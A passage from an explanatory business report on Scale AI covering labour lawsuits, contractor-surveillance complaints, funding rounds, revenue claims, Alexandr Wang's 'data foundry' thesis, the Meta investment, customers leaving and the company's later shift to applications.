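In May 2025 Chloe Agape, who had started at Scale as a contractor and become a salaried employee, filed another wage suit. Agape alleged that Scale's time-tracking software ignored meetings and phone calls, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. A Scale spokesperson told the publication that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would defend itself against inaccurate claims.

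On the day Agape sued, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale that had been under way since at least August 2024. Scale said it was "pleased with the update" (quoted in Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). Gazetteer SF noted that the Trump administration was loosening enforcement of rules on contract work. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Scale had complied with the law.

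San Francisco's labour office opened its own investigation, limited to city residents who had worked for Scale in the previous three years, as Briefly's *Scale AI faces a new investigation into how it treats its workforce* reports.

In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleged that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny reports that DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of an entire work session. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). A company that pays strangers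 by the hour needs some way to check their time, but regulators will have to decide whether Scale needed to collect this much data.

### Who paid for the growth

Scale financed its expansion by selling shares in a series of funding rounds, the first of which were small. It received $120,000 through Y Combinator's programme in 2016. *Announcing Our Series A With Accel* (Wang, 2017) reported another $4.5 million the following year. By then, Scale was handling millions of requests a month.

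Scale's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, passed $1 billion in August 2019. Daniel Levine, a partner at Accel who sat on Scale's board, named Waymo and Nuro among its customers that month (Levine (2019), in *Our Continued Investment in Scale*). By December 2020 the valuation was above $3.5 billion (Porr (2020), in *Scale Raises $155M at $3.5B Valuation, Plans to Hire Across All Teams*). Four months later it had doubled to $7.3 billion (Kahn (2021), in *Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding*).

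| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2016 | $120,000 | Y Combinator | Not disclosed | Contrary Research |
| Series A | July 2017 | $4.5 million | Accel | Not disclosed | Wang |
| Series B | August 2018 | $18 million | Index Ventures | Not disclosed | Scale AI |
| Series C | August 2019 | $100 million | Founders Fund | Over $1 billion | Scale AI |
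| Series D | December 2020 | $155 million | Tiger Global | Over $3.5 billion | Scale AI |
| Series E | April 2021 | $325 million | Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Tiger Global | $7.3 billion | Wang; Kahn |
| Series F | May 2024 | $1 billion | Accel | $13.8 billion | Wang |

Some accounts of Scale's funding differ slightly from the company's own. Index Ventures dates the Series A to May 2017, two months before Scale announced it. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *Dragoneer and Greenoaks Capital Lead $325M Series E Financing of Scale AI* names only two of the three lead investors in 2021, both clients of the firm.

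In 2021 Scale told investors that it could sell AI to almost any industry. Wang (2021) wrote in *Scale AI's Series E* that the company was sorting products for PayPal and processing shipping paperwork for Flexport. But Contrary Research lists document processing and e-commerce among the products that Scale discontinued or only partly launched. In January 2023 the company laid off 20% of its staff after hiring too many people in the previous two years. The boom in language models then gave it a new source of growth.

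The $1 billion round in May 2024 was larger than all the earlier rounds combined, but only part of the money went to Scale. The company called it a mix of primary financing, in which a company sells new shares and receives the money, and secondary financing, in which existing shareholders, such as early investors or employees, sell their shares and keep the proceeds. Scale did not say how much of the $1 billion was primary. At the round's valuation, $1 billion bought about 7% of the company.

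Several of the investors also did business with Scale. Meta was a customer. Nvidia, an existing investor that bought more shares, had appeared on Scale's customer list in 2020. Amazon, a new investor, supplied Scale with storage and competed with it through its Mechanical Turk marketplace. The chipmakers Intel and AMD, which also invested, had reason to want AI companies to keep growing, whichever model did best. Meta's investment gave it a small stake in a company that also supplied its rivals, and a year later it bought a much larger one.

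### Revenue and profit

In April 2021, according to Gunderson Dettmer, Wang said Scale's sales had doubled in a year and the company was on track for $100 million of revenue over 12 months. Investors were valuing it at about 73 times that revenue. Reuters put revenue for 2024 at $870 million, which makes the $13.8 billion valuation about 16 times that year's sales. The multiple fell because revenue had grown almost ninefold while the valuation had not quite doubled.

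Wang had given Goldman a higher figure in May 2024, saying he expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1.4 billion by the end of the year, after tripling in 2023. Annual recurring revenue is the current pace of sales projected over a year, so it can be well above what a growing company takes in during that year. If Scale's monthly revenue had risen steadily from $28 million in January to $117 million in December, the year's total would be about $870 million and the final pace would be $1.4 billion a year. The two figures can both be right, but they don't show that Scale hit the target.

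Contrary Research cites an unverified estimate that is harder to reconcile with the Reuters figure. In that estimate, Scale's annualized revenue grew from $760 million in 2023 to $1.5 billion in 2024. If those were the rates at the end of each year and revenue grew steadily between them, Scale would have brought in about $1.1 billion during 2024.

Wang also told Goldman that "we expect to be profitable by the end of this year". The company declined to say whether this meant profit under standard accounting rules or a version that left out some expenses. In July 2025, a month after Wang left, Scale told Business Insider that it was not profitable. It could have made a profit for a few months in between, particularly if some expenses were left out, but it had not become reliably profitable under Wang. If the outside estimate of its gross margin is right, Scale had between $435 million and $522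 million left in 2024 after paying for labelling, from which it had to pay its engineers, managers, sales staff and other overheads.

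## What did Wang mean by calling Scale infrastructure, and how did the claim fare?

In an interview recorded for Accel in October 2023, Accel partner Daniel Levine asked Wang how an infrastructure company differs from "some random tool that people use". Wang answered that infrastructure supplies a basic ingredient that everyone in the field needs, and that the need for it has to grow exponentially as the field grows. His model was AWS, which started with on-demand computing and storage and let customers build whatever they liked from them.

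Wang named four ingredients of AI: computing power, data, talent and algorithms. He thought most algorithms were already open to everyone. He called talent scarce, but mentioned only computing power and data as things that would keep growing with the industry. He had in mind growth like that from OpenAI's GPT-2, which had about 2 billion adjustable numbers, to GPT-4, which had nearly a thousand times as many, according to reports he had seen.

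By 2024 the list no longer included talent. In May of that year Wang wrote that AI is built from three pillars (data, compute and algorithms) and that he had founded Scale to supply the data. He now called the company a data foundry, after the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. That September, in George and Wang, he said that companies like Nvidia supplied the compute, laboratories like OpenAI the algorithms, and Scale the data.

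Wang's shortest version of the claim, in the Stratechery interview, was "Nvidia for data". The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether Scale's contributors were then its equivalent of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Wang said you could think of them that way, though he admitted that the analogy breaks down at some point. The analogy is fairly weak, because very few factories can make Nvidia's chips, whereas a chemist who grades answers for Scale can quickly sign up with a competitor.

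The comparison with AWS works better. Wang said the laboratories' job was to work out how best to use human experts, and Scale's was to supply the people, software and quality checks, much as AWS supplies the parts programmers use to build apps.

### Would the laboratories run short of data?

Wang's case for rising demand began with the limited supply of public text that language models first learn from. He told Stratechery that even a laboratory that trained on everything people had ever written would run out by 2027 or 2028, a limit people in the industry call the data wall. He said that he and other AI chief executives had discussed over dinner whether compute, power or data would run out first, and most said data.

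Wang thought the internet lacked experts' reasoning as well as records of agents at work. In ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he gave the example of a financial analyst. A laboratory can get the analyst's spreadsheets, but nobody wrote down the thinking behind them. He thought synthetic data would give only a "one-time bump", perhaps tripling a laboratory's existing data before becoming repetitive.

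If all this was right, laboratories would have to pay people to produce new data, and data would take a growing share of their budgets. Wang put Scale's revenue at 1% of Nvidia's and said there would be an "incredible growth story" if data reached 5% or 10% of budgets. (Scale's revenue as a share of Nvidia's isn't the same thing as data's share of budgets, since each company has competitors, but it gives a rough idea.)

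It's too early to check the date Wang gave for running out of text. The jump in the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam shows that a shortage of text has not stopped progress so far. That is consistent with Wang's prediction, since he expected progress to come from other kinds of data. Scale's prospects depend on how much of that data laboratories have to buy from people.

AI developers need less human work wherever software can check the answer. Suppose an expert writes a task that asks a model to fix a bug in a program, along with tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model tries a thousand times, software runs the tests on every attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the expert spends ten hours writing the task and tests at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the human work costs $1,000, or $1 per attempt. Paying the same expert to read each attempt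 for ten minutes would cost about $16,700. With software doing the checking, another thousand attempts would require more spending on chips but no more on experts.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can improve through such training. It trained its R1-Zero model on mathematics and coding problems that software could mark, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched language partway through. DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples to the training of the finished model, R1, and people tidied up some of them.

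This weakens Wang's argument about synthetic data. He was probably right that a model learns little from copying another model of the same ability. But R1-Zero improved well beyond its starting ability by learning from its own attempts, because the checking software gave it new information about whether each answer was correct.

Wang had partly foreseen this. He told ChinaTalk that models would also learn by trial and error in game-like environments, and that human experts would have to build those environments. Experts still write tasks and tests, and software can't yet grade a legal opinion the way it grades arithmetic. But one well-made task can now support a lot of training, so the need for human work doesn't have to grow as fast as the models do, which is a problem for the second half of Wang's definition.

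Scale's revenue also fell relative to Nvidia's, although Wang had hoped for a rise. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025 and more than $200 billion in the following year. Scale's was $870 million in 2024 and, the company told Forbes, just under $1 billion in 2025. That took it from about 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue to less than 0.5%.

Scale was only part of the market, though. Reuters reported in July 2025 that its competitor Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024. Together, the two companies' revenue that year was at least 1.4% of Nvidia's, and laboratories also produce data themselves. So the share of money going to human data may well have held steady or grown a little, but it seems to have grown much less than Wang expected, and a good part of the money went to companies other than Scale.

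### Working for competitors

Scale's customers competed with one another, so Thompson asked Wang whether they would all end up with the same data. Wang replied that laboratories compete on their methods for using experts, and that Scale did not pass one laboratory's methods to another unless the first had published them. If Scale and a customer designed a new screen for collecting judgements, Scale would not by default show it to anyone else.

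General lessons about how to train and manage contributors did go into the platform that all customers used. Thompson pointed out that these lessons are hard to separate from what belongs to one customer. A laboratory might discover that chemists catch more mistakes when they see a model's reasoning one step at a time. Under Wang's rule, the screen that displays the steps would belong to that laboratory, but the lesson could plausibly reach its competitors.

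AWS has a similar conflict, since Amazon competes with many of the companies that rent its computers, and most of them stay. But Amazon can store a company's files without anybody reading them, while Scale's staff and contributors have to read what a laboratory sends to grade it. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading criteria and product plans among what customers hand over.

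Scale itself has argued that training data reflects the priorities of the laboratory that ordered it and shows where its work is heading. Fenkell (2026) makes this argument on Scale's blog, in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, to explain the company's long-standing refusal to sell data to Chinese laboratories, and writes that Scale has turned down revenue as a result. If the argument is right, Google has good reason to keep its orders away from a supplier with close ties to Meta.

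### Meta buys 49%

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for 49% of the company. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) describes the stake as non-voting and puts Scale's resulting valuation at $29 billion, more than twice its valuation a year earlier. Wang told staff that the proceeds would go to shareholders, including employees with vested shares, so the investment was not mainly funding for Scale's growth.

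Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and kept a seat on Scale's board. It's hard to say how much of the price was for him and how much was for the company. Meta was already a customer, so it didn't need to spend that much to get Scale's data. Talent, which Wang had dropped from his list of ingredients, probably accounts for some of the price.

Customers reacted within days. According to Sacra, Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, nearly a quarter of Scale's revenue the year before, but then pulled back. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. In Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), a spokesperson said that Scale met a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal and had been looking for suppliers of more specialised data.

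Sacra dates OpenAI's withdrawal to after the Meta deal, and OpenAI had some reason to play down a supplier that now had ties to a competitor. But the spokesperson's account, in which OpenAI was already leaving, is more damaging to Wang's claim. It would mean that OpenAI, which had worked with Scale on language models since 2019, had found it could manage without Scale while Scale was still independent. If the deal drove OpenAI away instead, Scale lost an important customer through one unusual decision about ownership.

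Scale responded that it remained independent and would keep protecting its customers' data. Meta's lack of votes supports the claim of independence, but Scale AI (2026) lists Wang as chairman of its board, and he also runs AI at Meta. Nothing suggests that Scale has leaked a customer's secrets to Meta, but a laboratory that can use other suppliers may see no reason to take the risk.

In July 2025 Scale cut about 14% of its workforce. According to HR Grapevine (2025), interim chief executive Jason Droege wrote that the changes would help Scale win back customers that had "slowed down" their work. Scale would give less priority to generative AI projects with little room to grow. It also planned to hire hundreds of people that year to serve businesses and governments.

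### Where the customers could go

Laboratories could leave quickly because other companies were ready to take the work. Surge AI had grown without outside investors and, according to the Reuters figures, was already bigger than Scale in 2024, before Meta's deal. Mercor, which began by using AI to recruit staff for other companies, now finds professionals to write and grade training tasks. Investors valued it at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October. Sacra argues that the work had shifted in the rivals' favour, because laboratories now want small groups of verified experts more than the huge general workforce Scale had assembled.

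A laboratory can also change data supplier much more easily than it can leave AWS. A company that runs its product on AWS has to move its files and rewrite software while customers are using it. A laboratory that has bought a dataset keeps it, and can order the next one from anybody who can find the right experts. Wang had told Stratechery that Scale's network of experts would be very difficult to copy in full. He may have been right, but Mercor could win a contract for, say, tax lawyers without copying the whole network.

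So laboratories still depend on human data, but not on any particular company to supply it. Contrary Research's description of labelling as a commodity business fits these events better than the comparison with Nvidia does. In *Ten Years of Scale*, Droege (2026) writes that Scale was founded on the unpopular belief that data matters as much as models and computing power, and that the belief proved correct. The belief can be correct even if most of the benefit goes to the laboratories and to Scale's competitors.

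### Scale after Wang

Droege, who had built the delivery service Uber Eats, moved Scale's investment towards applications, meaning AI systems built for a particular organisation. In his first public interview as chief executive, he said Scale was moving beyond labelling, with a focus on government (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025)). He pitched Scale on reliability, telling Axios (2026) that AI was often too unreliable for work in which mistakes are expensive. Forbes names the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the film company Paramount and the network equipment maker Cisco as customers, and Scale has since added BP and the Mayo Clinic.

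Scale survived, though many people had expected it to collapse. Heath (2026) reports in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that the company reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion and signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. Scale AI says in *Scale's Next Era* (2026) that 2025 was its highest-revenue year, driven by more than $1 billion in new business.

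Even so, Scale's revenue grew by at most 15% in 2025, and not all of it came from data. In September 2025 Droege put the applications business at $200–300 million and called the data business "very, very large" (OODA Loop's *Scale AI's Jason Droege*). If the applications figure covers a full year, data brought in roughly $700–800 million in 2025. Scale hasn't published the same split for 2024, so data revenue could have risen a little or fallen, but it can't have grown at close to the rate that had attracted investors.

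Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became chief executive on August 10, 2026. When Scale announced his appointment, it said applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months, or by about the end of January 2028. That could happen because applications grow, because data shrinks, or both. DeSouza also expects the need for labelling to keep growing, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

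Wang's reasoning from 2024 supports the change of direction. He told George that renting out models would probably be a mediocre business, and that the good businesses would be below the models, in chips and cloud computing, or above them, in applications. Scale is now moving from below the models to above them. Its ties to Meta should also matter less there, because a hospital, for example, isn't competing with Meta to build the best model. Paul Vogel, Scale's incoming finance chief, told Estrada that the company is "model agnostic", so customers can use whichever models they like.

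There is still a reasonable case that Scale supplies leading AI labs. Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026) quotes deSouza as saying that the company is deepening its work with them. Lenny's Newsletter's *First interview with Scale AI's CEO* introduces Scale as a supplier to every major AI lab, though this comes from a podcast host introducing a guest. Scale's own claims have become more modest. In 2023 Wang said that every major language model was built on its data engine, and in 2024 that it powered "nearly every leading AI model". By July 2026 the company claimed "many of the major frontier labs". Estrada's list of current customers includes only one such lab, Meta.

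In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that works with these laboratories. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider report, lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves, so either some of the work has come back since 2025 or the list is out of date. Scale said it was still investing in frontier data and was reorganising the team around what its customers now need.
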